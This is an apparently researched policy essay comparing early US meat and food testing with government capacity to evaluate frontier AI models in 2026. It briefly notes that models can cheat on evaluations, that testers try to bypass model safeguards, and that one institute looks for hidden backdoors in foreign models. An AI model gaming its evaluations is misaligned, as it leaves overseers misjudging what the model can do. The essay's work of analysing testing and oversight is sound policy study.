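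The volume of pork tested depended on foreign orders. Houck gives an average of 38.4 million pounds a year from fiscal 1892 to 1906, with a high of 120 million in 1898 and a low of 8 million in 1903. The test had succeeded in ending the European pork bans within months. The packers had feared that it would slow their plants and damage the meat, but by 1900 they were urging the bureau to extend it whenever the market was good.

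It was much worse at finding worms. In 1885 Salmon mocked the Prussian examiners for their dirty lenses and claimed that trained American microscopists "would not overlook a single case" (quoted in Alan Olmstead's *The First Line of Defense*, 2009). The government had given up that position by 20 November 1897, when the Secretary of State, John Sherman, instructed the American ambassador in Berlin to tell the Germans that the United States could not give "an absolute guaranty" that inspected pork was free of trichinae (*Mr. Sherman to Mr. White*). The worms were tiny and could be anywhere in a carcass, so finding every infected carcass was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

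The bureau's own studies later confirmed this. In some carcasses, examiners found the parasite only after looking at twenty or more samples. Suppose one sample in twenty from a lightly infected hog contains a worm. An examiner who looks at three samples will miss the infection 86% of the time, and one who looks at twenty will still miss it 36% of the time.

### How bad was the German test?

American officials also used trichinosis cases in Germany to argue that microscopic inspection failed. Sherman's note attributed 1,815 of the 4,596 German cases from 1881 to 1895, or 39 per cent, to pork that German examiners had passed. Houck puts the share at about a third over eighteen years. Olmstead gives 53 per cent for 1881 to 1898, from the work of Charles Wardell Stiles, an American zoologist whom the government sent to Germany for two years to investigate. All three figures come from Americans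 defending American pork or from later writers relying on them, and the counts probably treated cases of uncertain origin differently.

These figures don't measure how many infected pigs the examiners missed. If officials examine nearly all the pork in a country, nearly all the remaining cases will come from examined pork, however good the test is. Judging the test requires knowing how many infected pigs the examiners caught, and the fall in German cases by the 1890s suggests that they caught many.

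Later evidence also supports this. In the 1930s the American government scientist Maurice Hall compared autopsies and concluded that Americans were about twice as likely as Germans to carry trichinae, although Germans ate more raw pork. Differences in pig feed may explain some of the gap, but the finding is still hard to reconcile with Stiles's view that the German system was mostly a waste of money.

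Stiles's second objection was that inspection gave people a false sense of security. Davies (1997), in *Food safety and its impact on domestic and export markets*, lists this among the likely reasons the United States never examined pork for its own consumers. A stamp could do harm if it persuaded people to eat raw pork they would otherwise have cooked. This worry was reasonable in America, where people mostly cooked their pork already, but weaker in Germany, where, as Spiekermann shows, experts chose microscopic inspection because they did not believe people would give up raw pork.

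The better American argument against examining hogs was the cost. At the bureau's 1894 price, examining the 23 million hogs it inspected in fiscal 1900 would have cost about $1.5 million, nearly twice what all federal meat inspection cost in 1906. Stiles estimated that examining every hog in the country would cost $3 million to $4 million a year, to prevent a disease that seemed to kill only a handful of Americans.

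### Why the government dropped it

The bureau stopped the microscopic examination of pork at the end of fiscal 1906, when the new meat law replaced it. Houck explains that some European countries had begun re-examining American pork regardless of its certificate, so American inspection no longer had any benefit. Olmstead stresses the bureau's finding that the examination missed too many infected animals.

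Both reasons are true, but the timing fits Houck's better. The government had known about the missed worms since at least 1897 and went on issuing certificates for nine more years, including 1898, the busiest year of all. It gave up the test after Germany had largely closed its market to American meat. The test was always meant to satisfy foreign governments, as American officials openly said, and it lasted as long as it reassured them, despite its poor record at finding worms.

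### Killing the parasite instead

For about ten years after 1906, the bureau had no rule against live trichinae in pork. Its scientists eventually stopped trying to find infected pigs and solved the problem for one class of products another way.

In 1913 Brayton Ransom, a zoologist at the bureau, discovered that cold kills trichinae, contrary to what scientists had believed. Keeping pork at or below 5°F (−15°C) for twenty days made it harmless. Earlier writers had disagreed about how much heat was needed to kill the worms. Later experiments settled the question, and the bureau adopted 137°F (58°C) as its standard. It also tested curing methods. From about 1916, plants under federal inspection had to use heat, cold or an approved cure on any pork product that people usually ate uncooked, such as some sausages and hams. They also had to heat products sold as cooked to a temperature that killed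 the worms. The rule did not cover fresh pork, because the bureau saw no practical way to protect people who ate it raw.

The treatment worked no matter how many worms a hog carried, so nobody had to know which hogs were infected. An inspector only had to check the temperature and how many days the treatment had lasted.

American officials had told foreign governments for decades that curing killed trichinae, and nearly all the pork that the country exported was cured. In 1920, as Olmstead recounts, the department's own scientists reported that these assurances were based only on opinion. The curing experiments showed that some widely used cures left dangerous numbers of worms alive. Houck nevertheless wrote in 1924 that "thorough curing" had long been known to be effective, and that European buyers had never been in serious danger. His argument depends largely on the word "thorough". In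 the same book, Houck acknowledged that hardly anybody had done the experiments before 1914.

Houck also reported that nobody had traced a case of trichinosis to pork treated under the new rule. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because doctors rarely recognised the disease. Around 1940, researchers at the National Institute of Health pooled 11,931 post-mortems and found that about one American in six had caught trichinae at some time. Doctors were then reporting a few hundred cases a year, but Olmstead estimates the true number at 40,000 or more. Most of these cases probably came from fresh pork or from plants that no federal inspector visited, so the figures do not show that the rule failed.

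In the end, a change on the farm nearly removed trichinosis from the United States. Pigs caught trichinae largely from garbage that contained raw pork scraps. Public health officials had long wanted farmers to cook the garbage, but farmers and packers had resisted. In 1952 another disease that spread the same way swept through American herds and, unlike trichinosis, threatened farmers' income. By 1957 all but one state required farmers to cook the garbage. From 1997 to 2001 the country averaged 12 reported cases of trichinosis a year and no deaths. Veterinary officials still do not rely on inspectors to find the worm. "It's not something you can inspect for," one told The National Provisioner, a meat trade magazine.

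### Sight, touch and smell

For everything except trichinae, meat inspectors relied on their senses. A sick animal might limp, breathe badly or lie down while the others stood. After slaughter, an inspector could see abscesses, feel lumps in the glands and organs, and smell decay. Inspectors needed training, and much of what the bureau taught them came from Germany. In 1911 two of the bureau's scientists published an American edition of a Saxon professor's manual, Edelmann (1911), *Text-Book of Meat Hygiene*, with 152 illustrations.

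Pew Charitable Trusts' *Safer Meat and Poultry Require Updated Slaughter Inspection Practices* (2017) argues that this method suited the main dangers of 1906, and says inspectors could detect tuberculosis, brucellosis (a bacterial infection of livestock) and trichinosis with their senses. It is wrong about trichinosis, as the bureau's trouble with the microscope shows, but largely right about tuberculosis, which leaves visible damage in the organs. Inspectors usually cut out the damaged parts and passed the rest for food.

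But inspectors saw the damage only after the animal was dead, and a cow could give infected milk for years before that. Tuberculin, an extract of the tuberculosis bacterium, detected the disease much earlier, because an infected cow reacts to an injection of it even if she looks healthy. In fiscal 1894 the bureau was already making enough tuberculin for state officials to give 5,500 injections, but a national campaign to test herds and slaughter infected cattle did not begin until 1917. Between then and 1940, veterinarians gave about 232 million tests and ordered the slaughter of 3.8 million cattle.

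Cheating caused part of the delay. In 1910 federal agents found that dealers near Chicago were buying infected dairy cows cheaply, treating them so they would not react to tuberculin for months, and selling them with false health certificates. Olmstead writes that one dealer, James Dorsey, knowingly infected at least 10,000 herds in three countries. Moving diseased cattle across a state line was already a crime, but the government had to prove that the dealer knew about the disease, and stopping the trade took more than three years. Many people also doubted that the test was valid or that the disease in cattle could harm humans. The bureau did not have the legal authority and public support to rely on the test until more than twenty years after it was good enough to use.

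### Feeding preservatives to volunteers

Harvey Wiley's chemists at the Bureau of Chemistry could measure how much borax was in a sausage, but they couldn't tell whether that much would hurt anyone. In December 1902, while he was campaigning for a food law, Wiley began feeding preservatives to twelve young men, most of them clerks in the Agriculture Department. They promised to eat only what his kitchen served them. The newspapers called them the "poison squad".

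Wiley started with borax and boric acid. At first the cooks hid the preservative in the food, but the men worked out which dishes contained it and avoided them, so Wiley gave it in capsules. Deborah Blum told Scientific American that two groups ate the same meals but only one got the preservative. Wiley's staff also compared each man with himself, by weighing him and his food and analysing his urine and faeces before, during and after the weeks he took it.

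At about four grams a day, most of the men lost their appetites and some became too ill to work. Wiley concluded that even half a gram a day was too much for a healthy man to take regularly. Over the next few years he tested salicylic acid, sulphites, benzoates and formaldehyde and reported against all of them.

Wiley's trials were careful for their time, and having any comparison group was unusual, but they could not support everything he concluded from them. Twelve people are too few to reveal an uncommon harm. If a preservative makes one person in fifty ill, there is almost a four in five chance that none of the twelve volunteers will fall ill. The men were also young and fit, while the people most at risk from a preservative were small children and the sick. Once the men were swallowing capsules, they knew when they were taking something, and they had read in the papers that it was poison,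 so worry alone might have led them to report a loss of appetite. The clearest symptoms came at high doses, so Wiley's conclusion about small doses rested partly on his belief that the harm built up over time.

Wiley was also campaigning against preservatives while he judged them. This gave manufacturers good reason to ask for a second opinion, though it does not make his measurements wrong.

### The Remsen board

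After ketchup makers and other users of sodium benzoate complained to President Roosevelt, he had the Agriculture Department appoint a board of outside scientists in 1908 to review questions about the safety of food additives. Its chairman was Ira Remsen, a chemist and the president of Johns Hopkins University.

For benzoate, three of its members ran separate feeding trials on young men at Yale, Columbia and Northwestern. They reported in January 1909 that less than half a gram a day was harmless, and that doses of up to four grams a day caused small changes in some bodily processes but did not injure health. The department then allowed benzoate in food if the label declared it, over Wiley's objections.

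Wiley believed that the board existed to protect the food industry, but its report on saccharin suggests that it did not simply serve manufacturers or its chairman, Remsen. Remsen had an interest in saccharin, which had come from his laboratory and which Wiley wanted out of food. Yet in 1911 the board reported that regular large doses of saccharin could upset digestion, and the department used that report to restrict it.

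The board's repeated trials at three universities were better evidence than Wiley's trials on a single group, but they shared most of the same weaknesses, since the board's volunteers were also few, young and healthy. The board's judgment on benzoate has held up well, as American food makers still use it in small amounts. On borax and formaldehyde, later regulators sided with Wiley. Much of the disagreement was about what to do when a short trial found no harm, which repeating the experiment could not settle. Wiley thought that a food maker should leave out any chemical he did not need, while the board would not condemn one without a measurable injury.

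### Agreeing on how to measure

A chemist's result was of little use in court if another chemist got a different one from the same sample. In the 1870s, such disagreements between British analysts damaged the reputation of the law they were enforcing. American government chemists founded the Association of Official Agricultural Chemists in 1884 because laboratories were disagreeing over the contents of fertiliser. Several laboratories would analyse identical samples by the same procedure, and the association would recommend the procedure only if their results agreed closely enough. It later did the same for food, and the first rules under the Food and Drugs Act made its methods the standard for federal cases.

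This was probably the most durable of the testing reforms of the period, and it was in place before the law that depended on it. It covered only what a product contained. In 1937 a chemist could easily have identified the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, but someone would still have had to ask whether it was safe to drink.

Meat inspection got its own laboratories soon after the 1906 Act. By the 1920s there were seven, in Washington, New York, Chicago, St. Louis, Omaha, Kansas City and San Francisco. In fiscal 1923 they examined more than 64,000 samples of meat, water, and the salts and other materials that plants used in curing. Inspectors examined 73.4 million animals that year, more than a thousand for every sample. The laboratories could catch a plant that used a banned preservative, but they did not check carcasses.

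### Outside reviews

The outside reviews of the bureau's disease rules in 1907 and of its inspectors in 1913 were favourable but less independent than they looked. Veranus Moore, a Cornell pathologist who served on both, had headed the bureau's animal pathology division in the 1890s. Stiles, the secretary of the 1907 panel, had also worked for the bureau. Their experience presumably made them better judges of the details. The other two reviewers in 1913, from the University of Wisconsin and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were specialists in public health.

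The larger weakness was that, as far as Houck reports, neither group re-examined carcasses that inspectors had passed to count how many were diseased. The bureau had done something similar for its microscope test, and the result helped to end that test. Without such a count, the reviews could show that inspectors followed sensible rules conscientiously, but not how often they were wrong.

### Bacteria on healthy-looking meat

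Salmonella is named after Daniel Salmon, whose bureau discovered it in the 1880s. About a century passed before the government used routine Salmonella tests to judge the slaughterhouses it inspected.

An animal can carry salmonella or dangerous strains of *E. coli* in its gut without being ill. During slaughter, gut contents or dirt from the hide can get onto the meat. The carcass still looks, feels and smells like any other, so an inspector passes it. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which now runs federal meat inspection, has described the system from 1906 to 1993 as one based on what inspectors could see.

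Doctors first recognised *E. coli* O157:H7 as a cause of human illness in 1982, after two outbreaks from undercooked ground beef. Grinding increases the danger because it spreads bacteria from the surface through the meat, where light cooking may not kill them. In the winter of 1992 to 1993, hamburgers from a fast food chain in the western states made 530 people ill and killed four. Within weeks, consumer groups sued the Agriculture Department to require warnings on meat, and the Secretary of Agriculture said that inspection had to improve. Davies notes that officials had begun planning changes before the outbreak, which probably sped up those changes.

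In 1994 the department began testing ground beef for O157:H7. In July 1996 it issued broader rules under its existing powers, though Davies calls them an Act. Every meat and poultry plant had to identify and control the points where contamination could happen. Slaughterhouses had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, which is mostly harmless but shows that faeces have reached the meat. Government staff tested for salmonella.

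The new tests assessed each plant as a whole rather than each carcass. A hog plant had to test only one carcass in a thousand. It failed if a single sample had more than 10,000 bacteria per square centimetre, or if three of any thirteen consecutive samples had more than 10. Laboratories need a day or more to grow bacteria from a sample, so testing every carcass before it moved on would have been slow as well as expensive.

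The salmonella limits were based on surveys of what the industry was already producing, and some were very loose. No more than 1 per cent of steer and heifer carcasses could test positive, but the limit was 8.7 per cent for hogs, 20 per cent for young chickens and 49.9 per cent for ground turkey. Unlike the old inspection, the limits gave the worst plants a reason to improve, but they did not assure shoppers that any particular package was free of salmonella. Since 1993 the department had also required labels on raw meat that explained how to handle and cook it safely. American doctors and officials had been giving the same advice about pork since the 1860s.

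## What capacity governments have to test AI in late 2026

When the Agriculture Department began using salmonella tests to judge slaughterhouses in 1996, it already had a large inspection force and could withhold the government's inspection mark from meat. Britain and the United States both set up offices to test advanced AI models in 2023, but neither has passed a national law that makes companies submit to the tests. The European Union passed a law before it had the staff to enforce it, and is still building that staff.

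### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and how it behaves, especially where it could cause serious harm. Suppose officials want to know whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Testers build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a hacker would use, and tell it to break in. They repeat the task many times, since a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They then compare the results with those of earlier models and human experts. They may also try to get around the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that should make it refuse such a request.

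A low score does not necessarily show that a model lacks an ability. Performance depends partly on "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and try again, so testers have to experiment to find out the most it can do. Microscopists who looked for trichinae in pork had a similar difficulty, because a clean sample did not prove that the meat was free of the worms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds that testers must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, or failed only because the question was faulty. Models can also cheat, which can make a high score misleading.

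Government testers need access to the model, and the most useful kinds, such as testing it before release or without its safeguards, require the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. They also need computing power to run long tasks repeatedly, and staff who could earn much more at an AI company. The Institute for Progress budgets a salary of $195,200 a year for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, or about $350,000 with overheads. Somebody also needs the authority to act on a bad result, for instance by delaying the release or requiring better safeguards.

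### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more towards national security and foreign models. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Donald Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

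According to its official page, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models. The page gives it the different job, too, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Harvey Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry also advised the firms it policed, but unlike CAISSI it had a law to enforce. According to FedScoop, Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

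Published figures for the centre's budget differ because of a loan. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The centre also had $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund that lends money to agencies. The Institute for Progress reports $15 million, which is the appropriation plus half the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives only $10 million a year, probably because the loan period ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September.

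At $350,000 a person, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. Some employees cost less, so the true number could be higher, but the centre is clearly small. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the centre's staff are widely considered some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI,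 and gave no reason.

Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The halt may have been partial, or may have come late in the month, because NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. Outsiders now have little way to judge how good the centre's tests are. The meat inspectors' work was easier to check, because packers, foreign buyers and rival scientists could all examine the same pork.

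### The June order and the voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The ArcaMax news site describes it as setting up voluntary federal agency reviews of new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says the order, number 14409, creates a classified government assessment. One of the fellows' projects is to add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the government's "trusted partners". The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August.

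Secrecy makes sense here because a public account of how a model broke into a bank would help others try the same thing. But the order lets developers refuse the review, and if the results stay classified, customers cannot put pressure on a company that did badly. The meat inspection stamp worked partly because railways and foreign buyers could see whether a carcass had one.

### Who makes the decisions in Washington

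The US government has shown that it can block a model. In 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The Commerce Department formally made the Anthropic decision, and CAISI appears to have tested one of the two models days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the outcome. By its account, the dispute was between people with access to the president, including the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, a former presidential adviser on AI and several business leaders.

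Export laws therefore already gave the government strong power, but no rule tied the use of that power to test results. A firm could lose access to its market even after passing a test, while one that failed might keep access if it had better connections. In meat inspection, by contrast, the inspector's findings decided whether a carcass got the stamp.

Access was uneven inside the government too. According to the Institute for Progress, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still did not have Mythos weeks after its release, even though the model's main danger was its skill at cyberattacks.

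On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which now sits above the centre, at least informally. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance as a member. The force had no budget or legal authority when Trump named its leaders, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

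The Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes two tasks relevant to testing. The president's science advisers will write a report on the risks of AI, and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

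The Force is also following up an accord that six companies signed with Trump in September. It is a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join. The one-page document had no penalties or dates. The White House published some dates on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have held a review by an independent committee of its board.

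The auditors have no deadline, and the companies will choose and presumably pay them, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. Still, the dates are close enough that anyone will be able to see by February which firms kept their promises. The June order offers no comparable check.

The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported on 8 November that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since Wiley's bureau was famous and his superiors still overruled him.

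### Britain and the European Union

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is much larger than the American centre, CAISSI. The Associated Press puts CAISSI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts the American funding as $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much, along with more than three times the staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

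The British institute has no power to compel a company or block a model, so, like CAISI, it relies on developers to give it access to their models. It seems to make better use of that access than CAISI does. When companies release a model, they usually publish a "system card" describing how it was tested. The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, since its results may have been kept secret and companies decide what goes into their own system cards.

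The institute also publishes its own work. In December 2025 it reviewed trends across more than 30 models it had tested, and reported that its staff had bypassed the safeguards of every system they attacked. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This influence within government depends on who is in office, though Britain has so far kept the institute through a change of government and a change of name.

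The European Union has legal powers that the other two lack. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and places extra duties on the most powerful. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents from a company, require access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to test it. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

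These powers apply mostly after a model is on the market, so they are closer to the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 than to meat inspection, though the fines are far heavier than those of 1906. The Commission has been able to use these powers for only four months, and developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote research and industry or deal with other parts of the Act. Certainly fewer could run a difficult evaluation. Appointing outside experts, which the law allows, can help with such evaluations if the experts don't already work for the companies.

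| Body | Staff and money | Powers | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (United States) | Less than a third of the British institute's staff; $10 million a year | None of its own | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, mostly unpublished since mid-2026 |
| UK AISI | More than three times CAISSI's staff; roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | None of its own | Tests of models and safeguards, with some results published |
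| European AI Office | More than 125 people in 2025, only some of them technical | Can demand access, seek a model's withdrawal and fine companies | Can test models itself or appoint experts, but has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 |

### What a better-funded American centre would cost

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed estimate of the centre's costs. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre, asked people at leading evaluation organisations what the work takes, and compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as the UK AISI. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, with little time for anything else. A centre able to do all the tasks the plan gave it would need $84 million.

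The second sum covers much more than testing. It includes $24.6 million for building tests and standards, $13.7 million for running the tests and following developments abroad, and another $13.7 million for recruiting experts, dealing with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies. The rest would go to computing, contractors and support staff. By the institute's ratios, the full centre would employ around 185 people and spend a little under $6 million on computing.

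That computing budget looks small if the centre has to pay for long runs of the most expensive models. The institute also assumes that many tests will last for years without major changes, freeing their builders for other work. This seems optimistic, given that the same paper calls Mythos and GPT-5.5 a significant jump in what models can do. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, even though it comes from a group that wants the centre to grow.

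One of its comparisons looks wrong, however. It says the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. But American federal spending is roughly four times British government spending, so the matching figure would be about $320 million to $360 million.

The sums on offer vary widely:

| Dollars a year | Where the figure comes from |
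|---|---|
| 10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| 15 million | The same, with half of the two-year loan |
| 20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill |
| 26 million | Institute for Progress, limited centre |
| 27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
| 84 million | Institute for Progress, full centre |
| 100 million | Draft Great American AI Act, for fiscal 2027 to 2029 |

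The White House's request, written before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out, would nearly triple the appropriation. Lawmakers on the House Science Committee wanted to go well beyond $20 million, Transformer reports, but a procedural rule barred them from exceeding the ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. The larger figures in the bills are only authorisations, like the $3 million for meat inspection after 1935, so Congress could still appropriate less. One bill to establish the centre in law, H.R. 8516, reproduced on Bill Sponsor, would make even the centre's existence "subject to the availability of appropriations".

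### The bills before Congress

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a draft in early June, would have given the centre a legal basis and a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The centre would also have licensed private auditors. Companies would have had to hire one but could have ignored its advice. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

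By December the leading bills had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to private organisations.

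The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, comes closest to meat inspection. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the public, or even the companies' own staff, could use them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that looked unacceptably dangerous, and CAISSI could limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. The bill also provides for civil penalties and emergency orders (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Senate negotiators have been working on another draft that would also let the government block models, but it would override state laws, Stan reported in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

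None of these is close to becoming law. Bills that don't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be introduced again. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately after it passed, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later, in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. The delay would at least give CAISSI time to hire the evaluators, since 28 people could not work inside every large AI company and also do the centre's other work.

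A deadline for testers would make the staff shortage more serious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if the evaluation ran late. Such a rule would bind companies only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The sixty-day limit in the 1938 drug law had the same weakness. The institute suggests that with only about five leading developers, government testers might be quicker and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from nothing. Five companies are far fewer than the 163 plants that meat inspectors covered before the 1906 Act, although each can release several models a year.

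## Whether AI testing capacity can be built before a crisis

CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 people, and hardly anyone who writes about the centre thinks that is enough. These writers disagree about when Washington will pay for more. Some want to hire testers and write tests now, because they think a crisis can enlarge an existing service but can't create one in time. Others expect Congress to provide substantial funding and powers only after something frightens the public. Until then, they would keep a small expert team together and have plans ready.

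### The case for building now

Jake Taylor helped set up the American centre in 2023 and now runs an AI company. He writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that one part of the plan worked. A consortium of more than 200 organisations developed norms on child safety, biological defence and tracing synthetic material, and its member companies brought them into the industry. The mistake, he writes, was where the testers were placed. They needed to work inside and alongside the AI companies, but the small team "had neither the funding nor the access to do it".

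Taylor compares this with chip-making. An engineer who tests only the finished silicon wafer learns that it failed, but measuring it after each step shows which step went wrong while there is still time to act. He thinks most AI evaluation tests only finished products, which developers replace every six months. He wants Congress to pay for the embedded teams that the founders left out.

The Institute for Progress uses the release of Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its skill at cyberattacks, to argue for a larger centre. Experts had warned for more than a year that such a model was coming, yet the White House had to set up a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The institute thinks a larger centre could have seen this coming, and that the administration could pay for much of the expansion without waiting for Congress.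 NIST has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and its leaders can move roughly 70 per cent of that between projects. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to the $84 million the institute recommends would take about 9 per cent of the movable money.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, wants a stronger centre for nearly opposite reasons. He argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) that a small office tracking the growth of AI computing could have predicted the industry's electricity shortage years earlier, allowing the government to cut energy rules sooner. He also wants Congress to authorise the centre by law so that a later administration can't redirect it. If Carpenter is right that agencies gain strength from supporters who have little else in common, support from both Taylor and Mahmood helps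 the centre.

*AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework*, by the AI evaluation firm Forum AI, bases its argument directly on the events of 1906. Forum AI expects that some AI system will eventually cause serious harm and that the response will be "swift, broad, and possibly clumsy". It would rather have independent certifiers in place first. The piece is wrong that Roosevelt's investigators confirmed everything in *The Jungle*.

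The 1906 laws also don't show that haste makes a law clumsy. The meat law passed 39 days after Beveridge introduced his first bill and needed little repair for decades. Congress had argued over versions of the Food and Drugs Act for years, yet that law had to be amended in 1912 and 1913 and replaced in 1938. The meat law more likely held up better because Congress had seen fifteen years of federal meat inspection and knew where it fell short. That experience is a good argument for starting AI testing early, but it differs from Forum AI's argument.

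### The case for being ready when the alarm comes

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer and senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks AI lawmaking goes through "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of change. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while until "some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked, or some people get hurt", and that Congress may then suddenly want to enlarge the centre.

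Bullock was describing a pattern, not recommending inaction, and he would like the American centre to be able to do what the British institute does. But if he is right about the timing, campaigning for $84 million in a year without a crisis is probably wasted effort. It would be better to spend that time keeping a good team together and preparing a bill and a costed plan for Congress to use when a crisis comes. Senator Beveridge's bill served this purpose in 1906 because it was ready before the Neill-Reynolds report came out.

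The AI Security and Innovation Act roughly fits this view. It would establish the centre in law, raise its funding to $20 million, and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST and whether to give it more powers. Bullock expects the extra money to let the centre do much the same work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Transformer adds that establishing the centre in law would make it more stable, which might attract more talent.

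A government that plans to expand quickly also needs people it can call on. In December 2025 the federal government announced the US Tech Force, which recruits about a thousand people for one or two years of technical work in its agencies. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. Mahmood, who argues for building capacity now, would add a Tech Force Reserve of engineers who keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. He suggests $100 million for a trial at the Pentagon, but a testing centre could use the same arrangement after an alarm.

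The Reserve would make it easier to recruit engineers from the AI industry. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers there at more than $500,000, over twice the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and full-time recruits usually have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. A reservist would give up much less. But an engineer who goes back to an AI company after his 130 days would have spent them testing a model made by his employer or a rival. The rule about shares exists to prevent that sort of conflict of interest, so the Reserve would work better for writing tests than for judging the results.

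### How fast money turns into testers

Both sides want a core team and accept that a crisis brings money. They disagree about how long it takes to use that money to build a staff who can run difficult tests and be trusted with the results. A small core team is enough if this takes a few months, but if it takes years, the team has to be fairly large before the crisis.

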